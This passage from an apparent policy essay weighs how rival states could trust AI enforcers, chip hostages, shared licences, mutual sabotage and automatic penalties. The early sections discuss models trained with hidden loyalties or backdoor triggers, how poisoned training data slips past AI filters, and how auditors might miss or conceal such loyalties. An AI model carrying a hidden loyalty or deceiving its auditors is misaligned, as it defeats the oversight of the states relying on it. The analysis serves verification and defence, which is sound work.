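Inspectors could also search the training data for evidence that someone put a loyalty into the model. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. When 1/8 of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were malicious. When only 1/32 of the data was malicious, one of the three that got the highest rating was. Finding even one malicious conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

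Subtle loyalties may leave more evidence than simple triggers because they can take more training data to instill. Lamerton and Roger's models needed about 60,000 training conversations to acquire subtle loyalties, while a simple trigger took fewer than 1,000. A more skilled attacker might need fewer than 60,000.

A simple trigger could be very hard to find in the training data. If 250 malicious documents were hidden among 100 million, inspectors would have to read about 1.2 million at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. An AI could read all 100 million, but if it wrongly flagged one innocent document in 1,000, inspectors would face about 100,000 false alarms. Some malicious data looks innocent even to a well-informed reader. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI filter failed to remove such data even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

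The later stages of training need particular care. Banerjee and Aarne think developers may check the data for these stages less thoroughly, because it comes mostly from private sources and developers may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Inspectors would also need evidence that the training records were complete. They could rerun parts of the training, although a dishonest developer might still combine records from two different runs.

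All this would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets. If the enforcer started out as one of the leader's best models, its training records would help the rival build equally good models. The two states could instead train an enforcer from scratch with public data and methods, but it might be too weak to understand the weapons it had to control.

### Training the enforcer together

In joint training, engineers from both states would approve the data and code, watch each stage, and sign each saved version of the model. This would make it harder for either state to add something without the other noticing. Both states could also insist on pairing every training example in which the leader is at fault with a copy in which the rival is. This would discourage a general bias, but it would not remove a hidden trigger planted elsewhere in the data.

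The two states could go further and hide their names from the enforcer, as teachers sometimes hide students' names when marking exams. But the enforcer would easily recognise a country from its coastline, its missiles or the language of its intercepted messages.

Joint training also gives both states a chance to plant a backdoor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of working with a rival. They also warn that cooperation could reveal sensitive information or help the other side catch up. An engineer who learned why the leading state's training methods worked could take that knowledge home without copying any files.

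Rival states have cooperated in limited ways before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Later in the Cold War, the two countries worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research may also be especially suitable for cooperation between today's rivals. This research would reveal far less than building a powerful AI together.

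### Keeping the model that passed

To stop anyone from swapping the model, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version and checking its hash at every stage of development. The hash doesn't cover the enforcer's instructions, its stored memories or the evidence people give it, so the states would have to check these separately.

An enforcer that controlled weapons might need copies of itself on thousands of devices. Harack and colleagues discuss several ways to show that a device has an approved model installed. The device could produce a fingerprint of the model it has loaded, its chip could require a licence for that particular model, or the hardware could bind the model and the device together permanently. They describe all of these methods as speculative.

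Permanent binding would also prevent the updates that an enforcer would need. But if updates were allowed, a device's owner could change it after inspectors had approved it, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Every update, even an honest one, would therefore need a new inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the second-lowest of four levels of assurance for AI companies takes months of work. With monthly updates, inspectors would still be examining one version when the next replaced it. States could let the enforcer receive new facts without changing its weights, but false facts could mislead it.

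### Who checks the checkers

AI systems would probably do much of this checking, because people couldn't read 100 million documents or hold 2 million conversations. Suppose the leader's AI examines the enforcer and reports that the enforcer is loyal to nobody. The rival must then ask whether the leader's AI is telling the truth. The rival could have a second AI examine the leader's AI, but would then have the same doubt about the second AI.

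A favourable report from an auditor is harder to check than an unfavourable one. An auditor that finds a hidden loyalty can describe the situation that triggers it, and both states can then run the enforcer in that situation and watch what it does. If the auditor reports no hidden loyalty, it may have missed one or kept quiet about it, and the states have no specific situation to test.

Each state would therefore want its own auditors, and would need to trust only those. But the rival's AI is assumed to be weaker, so it may miss what the leader's AI could hide. Adding a third country's auditor could improve the chance of detection. If the two auditors each had an independent 30 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, at least one would find it 51 percent of the time. The improvement would be smaller if both used similar methods. Harack and colleagues also suggest prizes for anyone who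 finds flaws in openly designed verification equipment. These prizes could let outsiders help test the auditors' tools without seeing the enforcer.

The states could also test the auditors with their own version of Anthropic's auditing game. The rival could secretly train some copies of the enforcer to favour the leader, and mix them with unaltered copies. If the leader's AI auditor failed to report the altered copies, the rival would know not to rely on it. The rival could thus measure the auditor's detection rate without having to trust its motives. The test works only if the auditor can't tell the altered copies apart from an enforcer that the leader has corrupted. The rival would still have to trust the chips on which the test ran.

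### How much confidence is enough

Supporters of an AI enforcer reply that rivals need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative, not proof. In the earlier example, where a fair enforcer was worth 5 to each state, a state would prefer the deal if the risk of failure was below 20, 10 or 4 percent, depending on the alternative and on how much harm a failed enforcer would do.

An audit can bring the risk down to these levels. Let $s$ be the rival's suspicion before the audit that the enforcer is disloyal, and $d$ the chance that the audit would expose a disloyal enforcer. If the audit finds nothing, and never accuses an honest enforcer, the remaining risk is

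$$\frac{s(1-d)}{s(1-d)+(1-s)}$$

The table assumes that the rival starts with a suspicion of 30 percent.

| If the enforcer is disloyal, the rival | Alternative to the enforcer | Highest acceptable risk | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets nothing | War, worth 4 | 20% | 42% |
| Gets nothing | Ordinary agreement, worth 4.5 | 10% | 74% |
| Loses 20 | War, worth 4 | 4% | 90% |

The best tool in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded 58 percent of the time, which would be enough in the first row but not in the others. The 22 percent average on the hardest models would not be enough in any row. A real enforcer could be easier or harder to audit, so these comparisons show only roughly how much the methods have to improve.

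The rival's starting suspicion should also depend on how much the leader could gain by cheating. Suppose a secretly loyal enforcer would let the leader take the whole prize of 10, while getting caught would lead to a war worth 4 to the leader. The leader gets 5 from an honest enforcer, so it does better by cheating unless the audit has at least an 83 percent chance of exposing it. If the chance is 58 percent, the leader would get about 6.5 on average by cheating. A rival that knew this might start with a suspicion of 60 percent instead of 30, and would then need a detection rate of about 83 percent even in the first row.

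In this example, a rival facing a leader that is willing and able to cheat would want audits that catch at least five in six disloyal enforcers, and more than nine in ten if a disloyal enforcer could do the rival great harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its highest level of assurance as "treaty-grade", and that level gives some idea of the access such audits might need. It requires continuous checks designed to detect active deception and a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management.

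The states could accept less certainty at first if they handed over their weapons gradually. In the earlier example, handing over the first tenth raised the rival's share of the combined strength from 40 to 46 percent with a fair enforcer on its side, but cut it to 36 percent with a disloyal one. The first step therefore raises the rival's expected share as long as it thinks the chance of disloyalty is below 60 percent. But years of fair rulings would not justify much more confidence before the later steps, because a disloyal enforcer could behave well until it held enough weapons to decide a war.

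## Chips and models held as hostages

States that don't trust a shared AI could back their promises in a much older way, by giving another state something valuable to hold. According to Forking Paths' *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages*, pairs of states in China's Eastern Zhou period (771–256 BC) exchanged "hostage sons", who were usually princes. In proposals for AI, the hostages are chips, models, or permission to use them.

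### What makes a good hostage

A hostage supports a promise if its owner badly wants it back and the holder can destroy it but would gain nothing by doing so while the owner keeps the promise. A prince meets these conditions because his father values him, his guards can kill him at once, and his captors have no use for him dead.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* illustrates the need for hostages with a Norse myth. The gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, and promise to free him if he can't break the fetter. They don't plan to keep this promise, and no power stands above them to enforce it. Fenrir lets them tie him only after the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth as a hostage. The fetter holds, the gods leave Fenrir bound, and he bites off Tyr's hand. The gods broke their promise despite the hostage because they thought a captive wolf was worth a hand.

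The holder must also be trusted to return the hostage. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a robber whose rich victim has no cash. The robber could take a hostage until the money arrives, but this won't work unless he can convince people that he will return the hostage. Similarly, a leader has no reason to send chips abroad if it expects the host to keep them no matter how well the leader behaves.

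*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. Both mainly involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. A data centre abroad is such an investment, so it can support either a promise by its owner or a threat by its host.

The table compares the main arrangements. The speeds are rough.

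| Arrangement | What a state puts at risk | Who can take it away | How fast | Main protection against blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a neutral country | Chips it uses remotely | The host | Minutes, by cutting the power | Several hosts with a small share each |
| Data centres on each other's territory | Chips it uses remotely | The rival | Minutes | The rival's own chips are at risk |
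| Mutual licences | The use of chips at home | The rival | When the current licence expires | The other side can do the same |
| Jointly held weights | The use of a model | Enough key holders to block a licence | When the current licence expires | No single holder has the whole key |
| Shared project | Access to the best models | The host, or a partner that can wipe the computers | Minutes | A neutral site |
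| Mutual sabotage | Its AI projects, without its consent | Any capable rival | Minutes for a missile, months for secret sabotage | Fear of retaliation |

### Chips kept abroad

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies would still train and run models on them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

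Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that two rival states would both guard and inspect. Normally, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. They see it mainly as a place to check compliance with agreements, but add that states could keep some of their ordinary computing there so that they would lose more by leaving an agreement. A state could post its own guards, as it does at an embassy, but the host country could still take the building by force. Construction could begin immediately, although no publicly known defences would reliably keep out hackers working for the most capable governments.

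The rivals could also host each other's chips. Suppose the leader has 1,000,000 chips and its rival has 200,000, and each moves half to the other's territory. The table shows what happens if the agreement collapses.

| | Leader's working chips | Rival's working chips |
|---|---|---|
| While the agreement lasts | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| If each seizes and uses the other's | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| If each destroys the other's | 500,000 | 100,000 |

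If the rival can use the chips it seizes, breaking the agreement triples its computing power and eliminates the leader's advantage, which gives it a strong reason to invent an accusation. If it can only destroy the leader's chips, it loses half of its own and is still five times weaker than the leader. The hosts should therefore be able to destroy the chips but not use them. Harack and colleagues mention hardware that stops working if someone seizes it, much as locks on nuclear weapons stop thieves from firing them.

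If only the leader sent chips abroad, the rival would be a bad host even with such locks, because it could weaken the leader by destroying the chips and lose nothing itself. A neutral country would have less reason to destroy them, but it could demand money or favours for leaving them alone. To prevent similar blackmail over verification centres, Harack and colleagues suggest building several in different countries. If five hosts each held a tenth of the leader's chips, a dishonest host could threaten only that tenth.

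The hosts would also have to decide whether the leader had broken its promise. An invasion would be obvious, but a blackout in the rival's capital might be a cyberattack by the leader, an accident or a trick by the rival. A threat to punish a small offence heavily is hard to believe, so Schelling recommends dividing punishments into steps, such as a small cut in foreign aid for each small misuse of funds. A host could likewise switch off 1 percent of the chips while it investigated, and switch them back on if it had made a mistake. It would destroy chips only after an unmistakable attack.

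Even then, a small country would have to punish the world's most powerful state just after that state had shown what it does to its enemies. The small country might well do nothing. This may be the weakest point of the plan, because the leader could foresee it.

States could at least move their computing to neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Schelling explains why this can help, using the example of two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to pay first, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one small payment.

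### Returning, sizing and guarding the pledge

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with holding a state's assets in escrow, one of which is deciding when to return them. If the leading state gets them back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. Chips are promising because their owner can use them while they are abroad, so it may never need them back. However, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI after about three or four years, so a permanent pledge would amount to a promise to keep sending new ones.

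The holder could instead return the assets some years after the leader reached an agreed level of AI. Patell and Guest think the rival could use those years to negotiate or to catch up. If it did neither, it would face the same danger later, as it would under a temporary AI enforcer.

The size of the pledge is harder to settle. To deter every leader, it must be worth at least as much as dominance. A fixed number of chips would soon be too few, because 100,000 chips are half of a stock of 200,000 but only 5 percent of a stock of 2 million. The states could instead agree on a share of the stock. If the share were half, a leader whose stock grew from 200,000 to 2 million would have to send another 900,000 chips abroad. The rival would have some warning if the deliveries stopped.

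Patell and Guest also suggest pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. These would keep their value as the economy grew, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to avoid losing them.

Another advantage of chips over money or art is that the leader may need them to win. Suppose dominance is worth 100 and an attack has a 90 percent chance of success. If losing the chips held abroad would cut that chance to 60 percent, the expected gain falls from 90 to 60, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter the attack. But this doesn't help if AI has already designed the necessary weapons and the attack takes only hours.

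A leader strong enough to crush its rival might still be able to take the chips back. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the escrow site at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

### Licences that each side can withhold

States could keep their chips at home and still give a rival the power to switch them off. Aarne and Petrie consider a mutual arrangement in which each bloc could refuse to renew the operating licences for the other's chips. They would not expect either bloc to do so often.

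Whether this creates a hostage depends on who runs the licensing system. Harack and colleagues point out that if the leader runs it while the rival watches, the leader can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the rival runs it, the leader's chips stop working when the leader leaves. Locks inside the chips could be extremely hard to remove, while locks on the racks that hold them might be fairly easy.

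Withholding a licence does no permanent damage, so a state can correct a mistake or match its response to the offence. But this may stop the chips too slowly, since they keep running until their current licences expire. With 90-day licences, the states could stagger the renewals so that one-ninetieth of the chips needed a new licence each day, but it would take 45 days to stop half of them. Daily licences would stop the chips much sooner, but a broken cable or a software fault could then halt a large part of the economy.

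The rival could use this power to demand concessions, as it could with a veto over rulesets. Limiting the switch to chips that train new models would reduce the damage the rival could threaten, but the leader could still use the models it already had.

Governments may worry that the switch could do more than they agreed to. Harack and colleagues report that when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology for controlling nuclear weapons, Pakistan feared that it might let the Americans disable its arsenal. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might similarly hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

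### Splitting a key

Several parties could share control of the licences by splitting the secret key that signs them. Suppose the key is 42 and we want any two of three holders to be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to the key once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third. The holders receive 47, 52 and 57.

The first and second holders' numbers differ by 5, so they subtract 5 from 47 to get the key, 42. The first and third holders' numbers differ by 10 over two steps, which again means 5 per step. A holder with only 47 can't work out the key, because it could just as well be 40 with steps of 7, or 30 with steps of 17.

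The same method works for any number of holders. To let any $k$ of them recover a key $s$, the computer chooses random numbers $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$ and gives holder number $i$ the value $f(i)$, where

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

Any $k$ values are enough to work out the whole curve, and the key is the curve's value at zero. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that fewer than $k$ values reveal nothing about the key.

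Harack and colleagues note that if all five holders must take part ($k = 5$), destroying one share prevents all future licences. If any three are enough ($k = 3$), the system survives the loss of two shares, but three holders can act against the wishes of the other two.

Holders can have more than one share. Suppose the leader and its rival have two each, a neutral country has one, and a licence needs four. Neither state can get a licence without the other, because its shares and the neutral country's add up to only three. If the leader or the rival loses a share, the neutral country's share can replace it. This protects against accidents, but either state can still blackmail the other by refusing to take part.

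States could put model weights in joint custody by encrypting them and splitting the key into shares. But anyone who saw the recovered key could decrypt the weights, copy them and never need permission again. Sealed hardware, such as FlexHEG chips, would therefore have to combine the shares and run the model without releasing the key or the weights. Each device could also require a fresh licence from the key holders.

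### Why a model makes a poor hostage

If a host destroys a chip, the owner has to replace it, but the owner of a destroyed model may have another copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card. Inspectors could never search a whole country for the card. To be confident that no copy existed, both states would have to control the model from the start of its training, in a building whose exits they both monitored.

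Even a leader that had no copy could train the model again if it still had its chips, data and researchers. For a model like the one in the earlier training-run example, this would take about a month, or less if the leader's methods had improved. The model would be a much better hostage if the chips needed to replace it were also abroad.

Because models are easy to copy, a state could offer its exclusive use of one as a hostage. A neutral country could hold a copy of the best model from the state leading in AI and give it to the rival if the leading state attacked. The leading state could not regain exclusive use by training the model again. But the rival would gain a lot from a successful false accusation, and if the attack was real, the model might arrive too late to help.

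### A single shared project

Rivals could develop all their most advanced AI together instead of pledging separate models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEG chips could help show that nobody was developing such AI outside the project, and give each member protected access to the project's models. A state that attacked another member would lose access to the best AI.

Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, because members of a joint institution can usually see how it uses those resources. The European Coal and Steel Community was one precedent that touched on members' security. But pooling resources doesn't prove that a member has no secret project of its own.

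The host could seize the whole project and become the leader overnight. A neutral site would reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues propose that each side in a verification centre might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data, and the partners could adopt the same safeguard. Any partner could then threaten to wipe the models to get its way. Backups elsewhere would weaken that threat, but someone might steal them. The engineers would also keep everything they had learned after a wipe.

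The leader would have to give up most of its lead to join. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political demand, though they think such a project might grow out of agreements to share models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

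### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage by rivals, even without any agreement. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded.

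They describe a series of escalating attacks that a rival could make. It would start by spying on developers. It might then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could escape these threats. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build, with saboteurs able to disrupt the work throughout. They want states to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

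Escrow still leaves the rival having to trust a dominant leader. Mutual sabotage, if it worked, would avoid this problem because the rival would stop the leader from becoming dominant. Mutual sabotage could also start now, while most other arrangements need new chips, new buildings or the leader's cooperation.

But an AI project is a worse hostage than a city. Schelling described the nuclear standoff as an exchange of hostages who stay at home, where the other side can kill them. Neither side gains from killing them if the other is keeping the peace. By contrast, a rival that wrecks the leader's AI project narrows the gap between them, even if the project was harmless. The leader could wreck the rival's project in return, but the rival has less to lose because its project is further behind.

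*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a data centre was breaking the rules. It also suggests off-switches that states would control jointly. These additions would make mutual sabotage much more like the licensing arrangement, and it would need the leader's consent after all. A rival that couldn't inspect would have to rely on spies, who might notice a huge new data centre but miss a better algorithm running in an old one.

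*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that secret sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary and urge states to develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects. This would help only while attackers stayed ahead of the leader's defences.

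A missile strike on the leader's data centres would also be the kind of preventive attack that a believable promise is meant to avoid. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in a later defence of mutual sabotage, say states can't trust their rivals with such powerful AI but don't consider how a state might deliberately earn that trust. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last decades. They expect the danger of sabotage to give states a reason to accept verification, which would let them build more capable AI without being attacked.

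## Weapons that cannot strike first and penalties that trigger themselves

A rival that relies on sabotage must remain able to hurt the leader, and it may lose that ability. The leader could instead build restraint into its own forces. It could make weapons, known as active shields, that fire only in response to an attack. It could also wire its most valuable systems to shut down if it struck first, which Patell and Guest call automatic degradation. Both ideas depend on a machine detecting an attack correctly. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept either today, and discuss them as options for a future in which preventive war looks much more likely.

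### Active shields

The idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1987), a book about molecular machines and advanced AI. At the time, the United States was considering missile defences in space. Almost any system that could shoot down missiles could also destroy the other side's defences or stop it from putting any into orbit.

Drexler's alternative was an automated system that would sense launches, assess whether they looked like a first strike, and fire only at very large numbers of missiles. It would be useless for enforcing a blockade. No general would command it from day to day, and its builders could make it unable to identify whose missiles it was destroying. It would then protect both sides, as a mountain range might have done in earlier wars. Other countries could inspect its design, components and production, or help build it.

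Simple automatic defences already exist. *Swords and Shields*, an article on autonomous weapons, mentions mines and systems that protect military vehicles and ships from incoming projectiles. It also notes that such defences can help an invader by protecting its forces from the defender's fire.

In the same way, a missile shield that never fires first could still make an attacker's first strike much safer. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear missiles, and the leader destroys 90 percent of them with drones and cyberattacks. The rival fires the remaining 20. If the leader's shield stops 95 percent of those, only one gets through.

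Drexler's design partly avoids this, because a shield that fires only at huge salvos would let all 20 missiles through. But the leader might not want a shield that ignores small attacks. A shield that protected both sides would also stop the leader's missiles, but not its drones or cyberattacks.

### What would reassure a rival

Patell and Guest give several conditions for active shields, drawing on a 2024 Oxford thesis by Ben Garfinkel. The rival must be able to confirm that each weapon has the constraint and that the leader can't remove it. For weapons that run on AI, this is the same problem as proving which model is on board a defensive drone.

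The constrained weapons must also make up a large enough part of the arsenal, and a fixed percentage may not ensure this as the arsenal grows. Suppose the leader has 1,000 weapons, 80 percent of them shields, and would need 500 unconstrained weapons to disarm its rival. It has only 200, so the rival is safe. If the arsenal grows to 3,000 at the same percentage, the leader has 600 unconstrained weapons, which is enough. The rival would do better to demand a cap on the number of unconstrained weapons.

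The rival must be able to check that the leader isn't building unconstrained replacements, so inspectors would need access to arms factories as well as the shields. Small drones would be especially hard to count, because an ordinary workshop can assemble them.

Finally, the shields must be impossible for either side to fool. The leader could fire dummy missiles at its own coast to unlock the shields, then use the shields against the rival. The rival could jam the sensors so that the shields stayed locked during a real attack. Patell and Guest point out that this also makes the rules harder to negotiate, since each government has reason to propose a test that it secretly knows how to cheat.

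An imperfect shield could still help. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would see its situation differently if the leader's weapons would probably work in defence but probably fail in a first strike.

### Why a limit on location is simpler

A rule against striking first requires a weapon's software to identify who started a war. Drexler's thousand missiles would be fairly easy to recognise. But the software would also have to classify an attack designed by advanced AI correctly the first time, and that attack might begin with a power cut, a swarm of small drones or something nobody has seen before.

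To enforce a location limit, a weapon only has to track its position. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace, even though it has the range to go further. States could agree on a map without defining aggression, and a simple navigation device is easier to inspect than a model that interprets a crisis. The owner could still try to feed the device false satellite signals, but would have fewer ways to cheat.

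A missile that can't enter the rival's airspace can't retaliate there either, so the leader would have to give up part of its nuclear deterrent or exempt it from the limit. The limit still suits interceptors and drones meant to defend the leader's own territory. But it wouldn't protect the rival's missile submarines in international waters. States may also disagree about borders. China claims Taiwan, so Beijing and Washington would struggle to agree on what counts as Chinese territory.

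### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest take them as evidence that states can lock weapons credibly, but add that the locks constrain individuals, while the military as a whole can still launch.

A government that installs permissive action links wants them to work, holds the codes, and can repair or replace the locks whenever it likes. An active shield would have to resist the government that owns it, which also employs the engineers who know it best. So although permissive action links are good evidence that a lock can withstand a hostile crew, they are weak evidence that it can withstand a hostile owner with years to work on it.

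### A penalty that runs by itself

Automatic degradation is the reverse of an active shield. The leader's weapons would work normally, but evidence that it had struck first would lock or destroy some of its key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike.

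This resembles holding chips hostage abroad, except that it doesn't depend on a host country being willing to punish a superpower. Patell and Guest note that a manual version of the switch may already exist. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

The states could choose how long the penalty lasts. A month without data centres might be enough to spoil a long campaign, while destroying them would matter more to a leader that expected to win within hours. But the more severe the penalty, the more the leader will worry about triggering it by mistake.

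### Missed triggers and false ones

Each mechanism can fail by missing an attack or by reacting to one that never happened. Whichever side would benefit from a failure has a motive to cause it.

| | The mechanism misses a real attack | The mechanism reacts to a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | The leader's weapons stay locked while the rival attacks. The rival wants this. | The leader's weapons unlock in peacetime. A leader planning a first strike wants this. |
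| Automatic degradation | The leader strikes first and loses nothing. The leader wants this. | The leader loses its assets without having attacked anyone. The rival wants this. |

A third country might also want to cause a false trigger, to cripple the leader and have the rival take the blame.

Patell and Guest suggest that hiding a signal may often be easier than faking one, since jamming a message takes less skill than faking one with a valid digital signature. That would make it easier for the leader to escape automatic degradation than for the rival to trigger it falsely. But they think the opposite may be true for physical sensors such as radar and seismometers, because faking some evidence of an attack may be easier than hiding every trace of a real one.

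Designers can't solve this by treating missing sensor data as a violation and automatically cutting power to the data centres. The leader would then gain nothing by jamming the sensors, but the rival could shut the data centres down just by cutting a cable.

Using several sensors helps, but the states must decide how many have to agree. Suppose there are three, and in each crisis each sensor independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a real first strike and a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting one.

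| Sensors needed to trigger the penalty | Chance of missing a real strike | Chance of a false trigger over ten crises | Sensors the leader must blind | Sensors the rival must fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 26% | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 27% | 0.001% | 1 | 3 |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree looks like the best choice against accidents. But a state that learns to fool one sensor may be able to fool a second of the same type, so the sensors would need to work in different ways and be controlled by different governments.

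The states would also have to trust the processor that reads the sensors. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. This would work badly for an active shield, because the rival could use its processor to keep the leader's defences locked while it attacked. With automatic degradation, the leader could block the penalty by supplying a processor that never reported an attack. If any disagreement triggered the penalty instead, the rival could use its processor to impose the penalty at will.

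### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The closest real precedent for a self-executing penalty is a legal mechanism called snapback. In 2015 Iran agreed with several major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Under Security Council resolution 2231, any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" and start a 30-day clock. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but they could not veto snapback, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to stop it.

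France, Germany and Britain started the countdown in late August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions formally returned on 27 September despite the opposition of these two permanent members, as the trigger's designers had intended.

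Those members denied that the snapback had worked at all. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal, and Russia accused the three European countries of violating it themselves. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative said, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia, China and Iran hold that resolution 2231 expired in full in October 2025, while the European countries and their supporters hold that only the parts suspending the sanctions expired and that the sanctions are therefore back in force.

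The snapback was supposed to revive a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the dispute stalled both. The UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel, but they never won approval. The argument over who should lead the committee also held up appointments to the Council's other committees for a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 Council members supported, the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

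VOA reported that the United States accused Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the sanctions. The penalty had not restored inspections either. UN inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By September 2026, another war with Iran had lasted more than six months.

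The snapback made the decision to punish automatic, but people still had to freeze the assets, search the ships and write the reports. Governments that rejected the decision could refuse to do this work and obstruct others. Automatic degradation has an advantage here, because a switch can cut the power to a data centre without a committee. But if that single switch fails, the leader may lose nothing, whereas a penalty carried out by many governments can still partly work when some refuse. Countries that accept the snapback can still apply the sanctions, and could monitor them outside the UN, as a group of countries did for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024.

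Britain's representative argued that a notification by one participant was enough to trigger the snapback. If automatic degradation worked like this, a rival could switch off the leading state's data centres by accusing it of an attack. Requiring evidence would prevent that, but the two states would again be arguing about sensors.

### Whether anyone should be able to stop it

The Security Council could have halted the snapback by voting to continue the relief. Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic degradation should have a similar override. An override might let a dominant leader strike first and then cancel its own punishment, but without one, nobody could stop a faulty sensor or a successful forgery from doing enormous damage.

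Removing the override seems to make a commitment more believable. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) cites evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz that people see automated systems as commitment devices. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter to illustrate the danger, since there would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered.

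A simple calculation shows when an override is worth having. Let $V$ be the value of dominance to the leader, $w$ the chance that the override spares a leader that really did strike first, and $g$ the chance that it spares one that did not. To deter the leader, the penalty must be at least $V/(1-w)$, to make up for the chance of escaping it. The average loss from a false trigger is then

$$\frac{V(1-g)}{1-w}$$

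If dominance is worth 100 and there is no override, the penalty must be 100 to offset the gain, so a leader loses 100 in a false trigger. With an override that spares nine in ten innocent leaders and two in ten guilty ones, the penalty must rise to 125, but the average loss from a false trigger falls to 12.5. If the override also spares nine in ten guilty leaders, the penalty must rise to 1,000 and the average loss from a false trigger returns to 100. An override is worth having only if it spares innocent leaders more often than guilty ones.

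A leader that has just defeated its rival might threaten or capture whoever controls the override, which would push $w$ towards 1. As $w$ rose, the required penalty would soon exceed everything the leader could lose. Giving the rival control of the override would prevent this, but a rival that had faked the attack would never cancel the penalty, and a rival that had not faked it could still demand concessions in return for cancelling it.

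The choice is harder when there is little time. Diplomats had 30 days to debate the snapback, but a first strike with advanced weapons might be over in hours, so a penalty that required debate would come too late. People with only moments to decide may simply trust the machine. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to rely on it.

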